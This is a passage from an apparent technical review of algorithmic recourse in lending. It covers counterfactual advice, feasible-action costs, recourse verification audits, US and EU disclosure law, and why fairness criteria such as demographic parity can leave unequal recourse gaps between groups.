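Rescaling by the data can change the advice from one lender to another, even when the applicant and the score are the same. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes two lenders with different training data. For one, a year in the job is equivalent to $5,000 of income, and for the other, to $10,000. At the first lender's rate, a $20,000 rise for our applicant is equivalent to four years, so waiting 2.7 years is the smaller change. At the second lender's rate, the rise is equivalent to two years, so it is the smaller change. Neither rate reflects how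 hard it would be for this person to earn more or to wait.

### Feasible actions and what they cost

Ustun and colleagues replace the distance with a cost, and search only over changes the person could make:

minimise cost(a; x) subject to h(x + a) = 1 and a in A(x).

An action, a, is a list of changes to a person's features, and A(x) is the set of actions open to someone with features x. No action may change a person's age. An action may add a doctorate but not remove one, and it must leave the person with a whole number of credit cards. The person's recourse cost is the lowest cost of any action that satisfies these conditions.

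Immutable features can greatly increase the distance to acceptance, even when the shortfall in the score stays the same. Our applicant's score is 0.8 too low. If the applicant cannot remove missed payments from the record, the straight-line distance to acceptance rises from 1.13 to 1.6, and the nearest route is $12,800 more income and almost a year longer in the job. If the applicant's salary is also fixed, the distance is 2.7.

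To solve the problem for realistic features, Ustun and colleagues use an integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. They list a grid of allowed changes for each feature and work out the cost of each one in advance. A yes/no variable, vⱼₖ, records whether the action uses the k-th change on the list for feature j. The programme then solves

minimise Σ cⱼₖ · vⱼₖ subject to Σ wⱼ · aⱼ ≥ shortfall,

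using at most one change per feature, where cⱼₖ is the cost of a change, wⱼ is the feature's weight in the score and aⱼ is the change chosen for it. The solver returns either the cheapest action or a proof that none exists. In their experiments it took less than a tenth of a second per person.

For the costs, they suggest percentiles of the population. Suppose each extra $5,000 moves our applicant up six percentiles in income, and each extra year moves them up five percentiles in time in the job. If pay rises in steps of $5,000 and time in whole years, these are some of the ways to get the loan:

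| Action | New score | Largest shift | Sum of shifts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20,000 more income | 2.0 | 24 | 24 |
| Three more years in the job | 2.1 | 15 | 15 |
| $15,000 more and one more year | 2.1 | 18 | 23 |
| $5,000 more and two more years | 2.0 | 10 | 16 |

If effort means the largest shift in any one feature, the easiest action is a $5,000 change and a two-year wait. If it means the sum of the shifts, the easiest is to wait three years.

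Ustun and colleagues recommend the largest percentile shift for auditing a classifier because it is easy to interpret. A value of 0.25 means the person must move at least one feature by 25 percentiles or more. But the measure ignores every change except the largest, so moving five features by ten percentiles each scores the same as moving only one by ten. For advice to individuals, they prefer a logarithmic measure that treats gains near the top as harder. On this measure, going from the 90th percentile of income to the 95th scores more than six times as high as going from the 50th to the 55th.

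Solving the programme repeatedly, each time excluding the combination of features just used, produces a list of changes called a flipset. Our applicant's flipset has three items, one that changes income, one that changes time in the job and one that changes both.

Someone still has to decide which actions count as recourse. Ustun and colleagues print a flipset for an applicant in a German credit dataset that includes cutting the requested loan from $7,432 to $912, repaying it in seven months instead of 36, and getting a telephone. The classifier would approve that request, but a person who needed $7,432 might not call it recourse. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) rules out such changes by holding fixed whatever defines the request, such as the type of student aid.

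*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) adds that which changes are feasible depends on the person and the context, and that someone may be able to make two changes separately but not together. Writing this knowledge into a cost function by hand takes a lot of work, according to *Follow the Herd* (2026), whose method instead learns plausible changes from data. Learned costs reflect what people typically do, so a change that is common in the data may still be out of reach for a particular applicant.

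Ustun and colleagues found that routine choices in building a classifier can alter recourse without much effect on accuracy. Using records of 30,000 credit card customers, they varied a setting that pushes training to use fewer features. Everybody had recourse when the setting was low. As they raised it, the error rate hardly changed, but some people lost recourse, and the median size of the change needed by those who still had it rose from 0.20 to 0.39 on their scale. They traced the loss to a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted, and suggested replacing it with one for recent defaults.

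The choice of training data mattered even more in another experiment, on 150,000 borrowers. Ustun and colleagues trained one classifier on a sample of all ages and another on the same sample without anyone under 35, and set both to approve 10% of people. The median recourse cost for young adults was 0.14 under the first classifier and 0.66 under the second. Both audits used the same actions and cost measure, so the increase came from leaving young people out of the training data.

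### People with no recourse

Suppose our applicant needs the loan within a year and can't raise their income by more than $10,000 by then. The best score they can reach is 1.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.9, so they have no recourse. If the bank counted only payments missed in the last two years, and one of the applicant's two missed payments became more than two years old during the year, waiting would be enough, because the score would rise to 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 2.0.

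A linear classifier gives everyone recourse if it uses only features that people can change freely and doesn't reject everybody. If the other features can change only within limits, a single immutable feature can leave some people without recourse. Those limits are partly a matter of judgement. If an auditor sets no sensible ceiling on income, a classifier that requires a rise from $50,000 to $1 million will count as providing recourse.

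*Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) turns the search for people without recourse into an audit called recourse verification. The audit lists every profile a person could reach (the "reachable set") and runs the classifier on each one. If the classifier rejects them all, the prediction is fixed and the classifier precludes that person from getting credit. The audit needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any kind of model.

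In one example, a lender knows only whether each applicant has applied before and whether they are at least 60. Both features can change from no to yes, but never back. Of the 42 people who have applied before and are at least 60, 27 would default and 15 would repay, so the most accurate classifier rejects all 42. None of them can change either feature to get approved, including the 15 who would repay.

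The same thing happens with real credit data. The table gives the share of rejected people who had no recourse under three kinds of classifier.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Random forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FICO home-equity credit | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German Credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

On the home-equity data, boosted trees ranked applicants about as well as random forests but left fewer people without recourse, so a lender could reduce that number just by choosing boosted trees. Kothari and colleagues applied only constraints that hold for everybody, such as physical limits. Real applicants face more obstacles, so this kind of audit can show that a classifier leaves people without recourse, but finding no such people doesn't show that everyone has it. The method also requires sorting continuous features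 into bands, which may affect the percentages.

Ordinary tools for generating advice can hide the fact that some rejected people have no recourse. On the home-equity data, the popular program DiCE recommended impossible changes to 42% of the people whom boosted trees rejected. Ustun and colleagues' own tool had a similar fault with logistic regression when it enforced only simple rules for individual features. It reported recourse for about 99% of rejected people, although the true figure was 78%. The missing rules linked features, such as the rule that nobody can add two years to their account history without getting two years older.

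Kothari and colleagues also prove a link between recourse and error rates. Suppose an applicant could reach the profiles of 30% of the people on file who repaid. A classifier that wrongly rejects fewer than 30% of those who repaid must accept at least one of these profiles, so the applicant has recourse. The bank in the report's first example rejects 24 of the 100 people who would repay. The guarantee would therefore cover only applicants who could reach the profiles of more than 24% of those who repaid, which would be hard for somebody with a poor credit record.

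Checking one person at a time can miss other people in the same position. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches for whole regions of profiles in which everyone gets a fixed prediction. A lender can then find combinations of features that would shut out future applicants, even if nobody on file has them yet.

Because of selective labels, the lender's records will also contain nothing that could correct a mistaken fixed rejection.

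### Why following the advice may not work

The methods above mostly treat features as independent, as von Kügelgen and colleagues point out. Barocas and colleagues show how this can go wrong, using income and length of employment as an example. Suppose the bank tells our applicant to earn $20,000 more, and the applicant finds a new job at $60,000. Time in the job falls to zero, so the new score is 2.4 − 1.0 = 1.4 and the bank refuses again. The new job would have to pay $75,000. If the applicant instead stays in the current job for two years, a rise of $5,000 is enough. The bank's advice was correct only if everything else stayed the same, but changing jobs, the most obvious way to follow it, also resets the length of employment.

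The applicant may not know that time in the job matters, because an explanation that lists a few features leaves out the rest. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that their flipsets have this weakness, and suggest also listing features that must not change, or recommending slightly larger changes to leave a margin.

Advice about how to get a loan can also conflict with a person's other goals. Barocas and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to change jobs for better health insurance but is told to stay longer in their current one. But a higher income helps with many things besides credit, so it may be worth pursuing even when it is the harder option by the bank's measure.

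The remaining assumptions concern the classifier. Lenders retrain their models, and an applicant who waits three years to reach a score of 2.1 will still be rejected if this bank has raised its threshold to 2.2. Advice can itself prompt retraining. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) models applicants who raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. The score then predicts less well, and once the lender retrains it, the recommended changes stop working. Wachter and colleagues want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise the lender must honour. This would protect people who followed the advice, but a lender that gave poor advice would have to make the resulting loans.

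Advice can also mislead when increasing a feature doesn't always improve an applicant's chances. A model might favour people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so someone who waits too long would leave the favoured range. One of Ustun and colleagues' flipsets, for a 28-year-old, even includes an increase from zero to one in the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late. Most methods also assume a yes/no decision, while real lenders set an interest rate too, so a borrower may learn how to qualify for an expensive loan but not how to get a cheaper one.

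The lender could give better advice if it knew more about the applicant's health, family and plans, but Barocas and colleagues object that this would invade people's privacy to protect their autonomy. Writing the explanation also gives the lender some power over applicants, since it could steer them towards the loans that earn it the most. Offering several routes reduces that power but reveals more of the model. A competitor who sees "$20,000 more or 2.7 more years" can work out that this bank values a year in the job at about $7,500 of income.

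### Reasons and routes in the law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require a lender to disclose its principal reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau says in its official interpretation of the regulation that these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender "need not describe how or why" a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short.

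Under the interpretation, lenders can pick the reasons in two ways. One is to find the factors on which the applicant scores furthest below the average for people who only just passed. Suppose those people average $45,000 in income, three years in the job and 1.2 missed payments. Our applicant scores 0.2 points lower than they do on income, 0.3 lower on time in the job and 0.4 lower on missed payments, so the main reason for the refusal is missed payments, the one feature the applicant can't change. Such a reason may be useless as advice, but Barocas and colleagues defend giving it because people deserve to know what counted against them, particularly if it was something like race that they should be able to contest.

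A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to disclose up to four key factors behind a credit score (five in some cases). The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms, states that disclosing those factors does not satisfy the duty to give specific reasons for the refusal. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page, but the withdrawal did not amend the regulation.

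Many companies find their reasons for a rejection with SHAP or LIME, which score how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, call the result "reasons without recourse". In one of their cases, SHAP's top four features for a rejected person either could not be changed or would not have altered the decision. Two other features, monthly income and the number of credit lines, would have. Cheon and colleagues instead score a feature by the share of possible changes to it that lead to acceptance. If every feature scores zero, the person either has no recourse or needs to change several features at once.

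A rejected person may fix the problem they were correctly told about and still be refused under another rule. Arunkumar V describes a family refused public housing in the United States because its assets exceed the limit. The family also owns a suitable home, which is a separate ground for refusal, so it would be refused again even if it reduced its assets. Arunkumar V examined seven sets of rules, covering benefits and computer access. In six of them, for at least 95% of the possible refusals with two or more independent grounds, acting on any single correct reason would not have changed the outcome. These are shares of all the combinations the rules allow, and real applicants may be distributed quite differently. When language models explained such refusals, they often gave a true reason that would not have changed the outcome if addressed, although the strongest models named enough of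 the grounds in 92% to 99% of cases.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. It mentions explaining a particular decision only in a recital, which is not binding, as Wachter and colleagues pointed out in 2017. They proposed counterfactuals as a way for companies to do more than the law required. The EU's Court of Justice has since read the right more broadly. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a credit-scoring case decided in February 2025, it held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It added that telling them how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. But that data may include a person's age, which they cannot change, so even this explanation does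 not guarantee a feasible route to acceptance.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act grants a right to an explanation in "high risk" domains, as Cheon and colleagues note. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A lender could supply both without telling a rejected applicant what to change.

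## Why a fair decision rule can leave rejected people unequally placed

Two people can receive the same refusal and be very different distances from an acceptance. Gupta and colleagues rested their case for treating recourse separately on this fact, though they gave it only a few sentences. Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Demographic parity, equalised odds and individual fairness restrict the decisions a classifier makes about people.
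2. Those decisions leave open how far each rejected person is from the nearest profile the classifier would accept.
3. A classifier can therefore satisfy the criteria while rejected people in one group need much more effort than those in another, and it can equalise that effort while failing the criteria.

The recourse gap is the difference between groups in average recourse cost among the rejected. The argument that a fair decision rule can leave such a gap applies to demographic parity and equalised odds. Individual fairness needs separate treatment because it limits decisions based on distances between people, and recourse cost is itself a distance.

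### The same decisions at different distances

Suppose a bank scores income and savings on comparable scales. An older applicant has 2 for income and 0 for savings, a younger applicant has 0 and 2, and a third applicant has 4 for both. If the bank requires an income of at least 3, it accepts only the third applicant, leaving the older one 1 short and the younger one 3 short. If the bank instead requires income and savings to add up to at least 4, it again accepts only the third applicant, but the two rejected applicants are now the same straight-line distance from acceptance, about 1.41.

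All three decisions are the same under both rules, so any criterion that uses only decisions, outcomes and group labels gives the same result for both. But the recourse gap is 2 under one rule and zero under the other, which supports the remark by Gupta and colleagues that equalising recourse need not affect the decisions. The two rules differ only in how they treat profiles that none of the three applicants has. For example, someone with an income of 3 and no savings would get a loan under the income rule but not under the other. Recourse cost depends on such hypothetical profiles, which group criteria do not use. The second premise is therefore true, and would be true even if the bank worked out everyone's recourse before deciding on any application.

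The example relies on having few applicants. With thousands spread over every combination of income and savings, almost any tilt of the boundary would change the decision for at least one of them, so the two rules would no longer produce the same decisions.

### One threshold and two spreads of income

A counterexample from von Kügelgen and colleagues avoids this difficulty by applying a single rule to two large groups. The bank looks only at income, X, measured from its cut-off in units of $10,000, so a person with X = −1 earns $10,000 too little. It accepts everyone above zero. Incomes in both groups follow a bell curve centred on the cut-off, but with different spreads:

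X ~ N(0, 4) if A = 0, and X ~ N(0, 1) if A = 1.

The second number in each bracket is the variance. If A = 0 stands for older applicants again, their incomes have a standard deviation of $20,000, compared with $10,000 for younger applicants. Everyone above the cut-off would repay and everyone below it would default, so the bank's predictions are perfect.

For a bell curve centred on the cut-off with standard deviation σ, the people in the lower half are on average σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ, below the cut-off.

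| | Older | Younger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% |
| Average distance of the rejected from the cut-off | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Share of the rejected who are more than $10,000 short | 62% | 32% |

Demographic parity and equalised odds both hold exactly. So does predictive parity, since everyone the bank accepts repays. Yet the average rejected older person needs $16,000 more income to be accepted, while the average rejected younger person needs only an extra $8,000.

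Counterfactual fairness holds too. The causal model behind the example is

X = (2 − A) · U,

where U is a background variable with a standard bell curve in both groups. Take a younger applicant with U = −0.5, who is $5,000 short. The same person as an older applicant would keep U = −0.5 and be $10,000 short. The bank rejects both versions. Doubling or halving a number never changes its sign, so the bank's decision about a person never depends on their age. But for every rejected person, the cost of recourse is twice as high in the older version as in the younger one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues state this as a general result, their Proposition 3.4, which says that a counterfactually fair classifier can still have unequal recourse, both between groups and between a person and their counterfactual self.

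The counterexample depends on a hard threshold, as they point out. If the bank used logistic regression to turn income into a probability of acceptance, the younger applicant with U = −0.5 would have a chance of about 38% and the older version of the same applicant about 27%, so counterfactual fairness would fail. If the bank then accepted people at random with these probabilities, equalised odds would also fail, with true positive rates of about 78% for the older group and 67% for the younger. Only demographic parity would still hold, because the two bell curves are symmetrical around the cut-off. A probability reflects how far a person is from the cut-off, but a yes/no decision discards that information, so a criterion applied to probabilities can detect some differences in distance that it would miss if applied to decisions.

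It does not pick up all of them. For example, the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues compares the groups' average distances from the boundary over everyone, accepted and rejected. Both averages are zero here, because the older group's larger shortfalls below the cut-off cancel its larger surpluses above it. Training under that constraint would therefore leave the rule unchanged.

The recourse gap in the example doesn't depend on perfect prediction or bell curves, because two groups can have the same share of people below a threshold, with those people at very different distances from it. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (Keswani and Celis, 2022) proves a more general version for scores with a single feature. Even when a threshold classifier has equal acceptance rates, a disadvantaged group can need more effort to be accepted if its features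 have a different distribution, or if the same improvement is harder for its members. For example, opening new credit lines can raise a person's score, but the paper cites evidence that past discrimination deters African Americans from applying for them. Two groups with identical scores could therefore need unequal effort. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (Cavus and Yardimci, 2026) also reports experiments in which making predictions fairer did not directly make recourse fairer.

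### Equal distances and unequal rejection rates

The converse is easier to show, and von Kügelgen and colleagues treat it as obvious in a footnote. The recourse gap averages only over rejected people, so it doesn't measure how many people are rejected.

*Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two groups of equal size. A classifier rejects 100 people from one group and 1,000 from the other. The total effort the rejected people would need to get accepted is 10 in the first group and 100 in the second, so the average is 0.1 in both and the recourse gap is zero. If each group has 2,000 members, the acceptance rates are 95% and 50%. That is a difference of 45 percentage points and a ratio of 0.53, far below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

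Equalised odds can fail in the same way, because the example doesn't specify how many of the 1,000 rejected people would have repaid. If all of them would have, and none of the 100 in the other group, the recourse gap would still be zero.

### What individual fairness implies for recourse

The hard threshold in the income example violates individual fairness, but a small change fixes this without reducing the recourse gap. Suppose the bank rejects everyone $5,000 or more below the cut-off, accepts everyone $5,000 or more above it, and raises the chance of acceptance steadily in between. If the similarity metric counts a $10,000 difference in income as a distance of 1, the difference between two people's chances of acceptance never exceeds the distance between them, as Dwork and colleagues require. By symmetry, both groups still have an acceptance rate of 50%.

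A randomised rule has no single boundary, so we have to define recourse. If it means reaching a 50% chance of acceptance, everyone below the old cut-off needs the same amount of extra income as before, and the averages are again 1.60 and 0.80. The rule satisfies both demographic parity and individual fairness, but the recourse gap is unchanged.

The Lipschitz condition has one consequence for how much effort recourse takes. Let s(x) be the score of a person with profile x, which could be their chance of acceptance, and let t be the score they need. Assume that the bank measures effort and similarity with the same distance, d, and that the score changes by at most L per unit of distance between any two profiles.

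Take a rejected person x and any profile x′ that reaches the target. Since s(x′) is at least t, the score has to rise by at least t − s(x) on the way from x to x′. Therefore

recourse cost ≥ (t − s(x)) / L.

In the income example L is 1. A person with a 30% chance of acceptance who wants a 50% chance must move a distance of at least 0.2, or $2,000. If the bank adopts a stricter version of individual fairness with L = 0.5, the minimum doubles to $4,000. A smaller L keeps the chances of similar applicants closer together, but it also limits how much a small improvement in someone's circumstances can raise their chances.

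The inequality sets no corresponding maximum. Anyone who earns at least $5,000 too little has no chance of acceptance, and the inequality guarantees only that they need at least $5,000 more. Someone who earns $40,000 too little has the same chance as someone who earns $5,000 too little, but needs eight times the raise. In the extreme case, the bank gives everyone a 30% chance, which satisfies the condition, and nobody can reach 50% whatever they do.

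Research on adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to keep its output stable when someone slightly alters the input, provides a partial check on the lower bound. This training flattens the score around each training example. *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations* (2023) reports that recourse costs were higher under neural networks trained this way than under ordinary ones on every dataset, and that they rose with the degree of robustness. However, *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu, 2023) found that a variant which adapts the size of the alterations had little effect on recourse costs. Both results are compatible with the lower bound, because actual costs may be well above it.

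### Similar people already have similar recourse costs

One way to apply individual fairness directly to recourse is to require that similar people face similar recourse costs. If everyone can make the same changes at the same cost, every classifier meets this requirement, so it adds nothing.

To see why, write r(x) for the distance from person x to the nearest accepted profile, with r(x) = 0 for people the bank accepts. Another person, y, could first change into x and then follow x's route to acceptance. The direct route can't be longer than this detour, so

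r(y) ≤ d(x, y) + r(x).

The same reasoning works with x and y exchanged, so |r(x) − r(y)| ≤ d(x, y). If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one is 0.6 from acceptance, the other must be between 0.5 and 0.7 from it.

The proof assumes only that the classifier accepts some profile. It therefore holds even for a bank that accepts one favoured customer and refuses everyone else, and for the hard thresholds that individual fairness forbids. With a threshold of 60, applicants scoring 59.9 and 60 get opposite decisions, but their recourse costs are 0.1 and 0, because the distance to the threshold shrinks continuously to zero even though the chance of acceptance jumps there.

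The same reasoning limits how far groups can differ in recourse cost. A group's population recourse cost is the average recourse cost over all its members, counting accepted people as zero. If the same change takes the same effort for everyone, the difference between the groups' averages can't exceed the earthmover distance between the groups, as with acceptance rates under individual fairness. In the income example, pairing people with the same U gives an average distance of 0.80. Half of each group has a cost of zero, so the population recourse costs are 0.80 for the older group and 0.40 for the younger, a difference of 0.40.

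The condition about equal options matters because the proof assumes that y can turn into x. Suppose two applicants have nearly identical finances, except that one defaulted on a loan years ago and the bank never accepts anyone with a default on record. The applicant with the clean record might need only a slightly higher income to be accepted. The other has no recourse, because they can't remove the default and so can't match the first applicant's profile. Recourse is also unequal if two people could make the same change but it would be far harder for one of them.

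*On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) states a related result for methods that seek one action that would work for a person and everyone similar to them. If such an action exists, and similar people have the same actions open to them at the same cost, their recourse costs differ by at most the cost of that action. If any of the similar people has no recourse, no such action exists.

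Recourse costs can therefore differ between people either because they differ in the features relevant to the decision, as in the income example, or because they face unequal costs or options. Individual fairness restricts neither, because it applies to how the classifier treats similar people.

Applicants with similar recourse costs can also receive opposite advice. Imagine a bank that approves unsecured loans of up to $5,000 and secured loans of $15,000 or more, but nothing in between. An applicant who asks for $9,900 is advised to borrow $4,900 less, while one who asks for $10,100 is advised to borrow $4,900 more. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that this problem is unavoidable for some continuous models, because no method that scores each feature's importance can both direct people towards acceptance and give explanations that change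 smoothly from one person to the next.

### When fair scores do equalise recourse

The argument of Gupta and colleagues does not extend to every fairness criterion. Demographic parity compares the groups at one threshold, but a stricter criterion that compares them at every threshold equalises recourse under some conditions.

The connection is easiest to see with whole-number scores. If the bank accepts people at 60 or above, someone who scores 57 is three points short. The same person would be rejected at thresholds of 58, 59 and 60, but not at 57 or below. A person's shortfall thus equals the number of thresholds, up to the real one, at which the bank would have rejected them. If we add up a group's rejection rates over all those thresholds, we get its average shortfall, counting accepted people as zero. For a continuous score S and threshold t, this becomes

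E[max(t − S, 0)] = ∫ Pr(S < u) du, taken over all u below t.

Demographic parity equalises only one value in that sum, the rejection rate at t itself. In the income example, the bank rejects half of each group at the cut-off. With a cut-off $10,000 lower, it would reject 31% of the older group and 16% of the younger. With a cut-off $20,000 lower, it would reject 16% and 2%. The difference in average shortfall comes entirely from these differences at lower cut-offs.

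Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, call the stricter criterion strong demographic parity. It requires the score to be statistically independent of the protected attribute, so that both groups have the same distribution of scores and equal acceptance rates wherever the bank sets its threshold. They proposed it because a bank may change its threshold later. They measure violations by the gap in acceptance rates averaged over all thresholds, and prove that for two groups this equals the earthmover distance between their score distributions.

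Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, with the same weights for everyone. Each rejected person's distance to the boundary is then their shortfall divided by the same number. If the groups have identical distributions of scores, they also have identical distributions of distances, so the recourse gap and the difference in population recourse cost are both zero. Identical distributions are more than Gupta and colleagues aimed for, since their method equalises only averages and they leave equalising whole distributions to future work.

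The result depends on the bank using one linear formula for both groups. One method that Jiang and colleagues propose adjusts each group's scores separately after training, until the distributions match. In the income example, the bank could halve the older group's values and leave the younger group's unchanged. Both sets of scores would then have a standard deviation of 1, and rejected people in both groups would be 0.80 below the threshold on average. But an older person would have to earn $20,000 more to raise their score as much as a younger person would by earning $10,000 more. Measured in the original income units, the average distance would still be 1.60 for the older group and 0.80 for the younger group.

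A single non-linear score can also leave rejected people unequally placed. Two people may both score 40 when they need 50, but if each extra year in a job adds ten points in one person's region of the score and only one point in the other's, the first needs one more year and the second needs ten. Differences in effort can have the same effect. If gaining a point takes twice as much effort in one group as in another, its rejected members need twice as much effort on average to reach the threshold, even when the two groups have identical score distributions.

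Even when the conditions hold, the score may lose much of its predictive value. In the example, income is the only feature, and a linear score has the same distribution in both groups only if it gives income a weight of zero. The bank would then have to ignore income, even though it predicts repayment perfectly. With more features, such as years in the current job, the bank might find a combination that has the same distribution in both groups and is still useful, but there is no guarantee that one exists.

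### How acceptance rates enter the measure of recourse

All of this supports calling recourse "orthogonal" to predictive fairness in the weaker sense, as long as the recourse gap is the measure. Barrainkua and colleagues argue that the recourse gap is the wrong measure because it leaves out the people who never needed recourse. They average over the whole group instead. Accepted people add nothing to the total cost, so the average splits into two factors:

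population recourse cost = mean cost among the rejected × (1 − acceptance rate).

Suppose rejected people in two groups have the same mean recourse cost of 0.5, and the bank accepts 70% of the first group and 40% of the second. The recourse gap is zero, but the population recourse cost is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for the first group and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for the second. A member of the second group has twice the expected cost because the bank is twice as likely to reject them.

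Barrainkua and colleagues found this pattern in simulated data with a classifier that uses Gupta and colleagues' method. Rejected people in the two groups had similar average recourse costs, but one group had a clearly higher population recourse cost because the classifier rejected many more of its members.

A second measure counts only qualified people. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define social burden as the average cost that people with a positive true outcome would have to bear to be accepted. They were studying lenders who expect applicants to improve their scores artificially, for instance by opening credit lines, and who set a stricter threshold in response. Creditworthy applicants then have to do more to get the same loan. Under fairly general assumptions about costs, Milli and colleagues prove that any accuracy the lender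 gains this way increases the social burden. The measure factorises in the same way:

social burden = mean cost among the qualified rejected × (1 − true positive rate).

In the report's first lending example, the bank rejects 12 of 60 qualified older applicants and 12 of 40 qualified younger ones. If each of these rejected applicants would need a change costing 0.5 to be accepted, the social burden is 0.10 for the older group and 0.15 for the younger.

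Each formula contains a rate that a fairness criterion equalises, either the acceptance rate (demographic parity) or the true positive rate (equal opportunity). As a result, if the bank rejects some people and recourse costs them something, any two of these conditions imply the third: equal acceptance rates, equal mean cost among the rejected, and equal population recourse cost. The same applies to equal true positive rates, equal mean cost among the qualified rejected, and equal social burden. A regulator who wanted both a recourse gap of zero and equal population recourse costs would in effect also be requiring demographic parity.

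Without demographic parity, equalising the average recourse cost among rejected people conflicts with equalising population recourse cost. The bank in the first lending example rejects 44% of older applicants and 66% of younger ones. To equalise population recourse cost at those rates, it would have to make the average cost for rejected younger people two-thirds of that for rejected older people, which would create a recourse gap in the other direction. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) accordingly lists the two approaches as separate notions of group fairness in recourse.

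Barrainkua and colleagues trace differences in population recourse cost to unequal acceptance rates, unequal costs for the same change, and differences in where each group's rejected members are placed. Demographic parity addresses only the acceptance rates, so it does not guarantee equal population recourse costs. In the income example, the acceptance rates are equal, but the population recourse costs are 0.80 and 0.40.

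In that example, the social burden is zero in both groups, because the bank's predictions are perfect and it rejects nobody who would repay. The entire recourse gap falls on people who would have defaulted, and whether their extra effort is unjust is a separate question. Under the formula, accurate prediction also limits how much the burden can differ between groups. With a true positive rate of 95% in both groups, mean costs of 1.60 and 0.80 among the qualified rejected would produce social burdens of only 0.08 and 0.04.

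Equalising population recourse costs can also harm one group without helping the other. In the example with population costs of 0.15 and 0.30, the bank could remove the difference by cutting the first group's acceptance rate from 70% to 40%, if that group's mean recourse cost stayed at 0.5. For this reason, Barrainkua and colleagues also look at the social burden of the worst-off group, and they designed their training method to reduce burden rather than equalise it.

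The choice of average matters most when a lender changes its thresholds. Suppose a lender sets a threshold of 60 and rejects three of a group's ten members, who score 20, 50 and 58. They are 40, 10 and 2 points short, an average of about 17. To raise the group's acceptance rate, the lender lowers its threshold for this group to 50. Two of the three now get loans, and the third is 30 points short instead of 40. All three are better off, yet the average shortfall among the rejected has risen from 17 to 30 because it no longer includes the two people who were closest to acceptance. Averaged over all ten members, the shortfall has fallen from 5.2 to 3.0. If the other group's figures were lower to begin with and stay the same, this step towards demographic parity has widened the recourse gap but narrowed the difference in population recourse cost.

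## Experiments on whether fairness interventions narrow the recourse gap

The counterexamples prove that a fair classifier can leave a recourse gap, but they don't show what usually happens to the gap when a lender makes its classifier fairer. To find out, researchers have to measure how far rejected people in each group are from acceptance, apply a fairness intervention, and measure again. Few have done so, and their studies use different interventions and measures of recourse.

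### Altering the training data

Cavus and Yardimci ran the broadest test, in November 2026. They trained logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees on each of five datasets: German Credit, Taiwanese credit card records, FICO home-equity loans, Give Me Some Credit and Adult. Depending on the dataset, they compared groups by sex, age or length of credit history.

They then retrained the classifiers using reweighting, uniform resampling and preferential resampling, all of which alter the data rather than add a fairness constraint to the training itself. Uniform resampling duplicates records from under-represented groups. Preferential resampling duplicates or discards records close to the decision boundary.

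Cavus and Yardimci searched for recourse with three programs, holding the protected attribute fixed. What-If finds the most similar accepted person in the training data. NICE also starts from a similar accepted person, but is designed to change as few features as possible. MOC evolves a set of artificial profiles, from which they took the one closest to the applicant. They sampled at most 50 rejected people per group, which gave 3,357 evaluations across the datasets, models and programs.

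The main measure, proximity, is the average change per feature as a share of that feature's range. Sparsity is the number of features changed. Minimality is how far the new profile is above the threshold, so it measures overshoot more than effort. For each measure, the gap is the unprivileged group's average minus the privileged group's, and a negative result counts as zero.

Reweighting raised the mean proximity gap from 0.0076 to 0.0121, and uniform resampling raised it to 0.0125. Both increases are small. For an applicant with 20 features, the 0.0045 increase from reweighting is equivalent to moving one feature by a further 9% of its range. Preferential resampling lowered the sparsity gap to 0.144 features and more than halved the minimality gap.

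Cavus and Yardimci treat an acceptance ratio from 0.80 to 1.25 as fair. The second column of the table counts the combinations of dataset and model whose ratio started outside this range and ended inside it. The last column is women's true positive rate divided by men's on the Adult dataset.

| Method | Acceptance ratios repaired, out of 9 | Minimality gap | True positive ratio on Adult |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
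| None | – | 0.200 | 0.91–0.93 |
| Reweighting | 2 | 0.234 | 1.25–1.31 |
| Uniform resampling | 2 | 0.270 | 1.09–1.29 |
| Preferential resampling | 8 | 0.093 | 1.61–1.77 |

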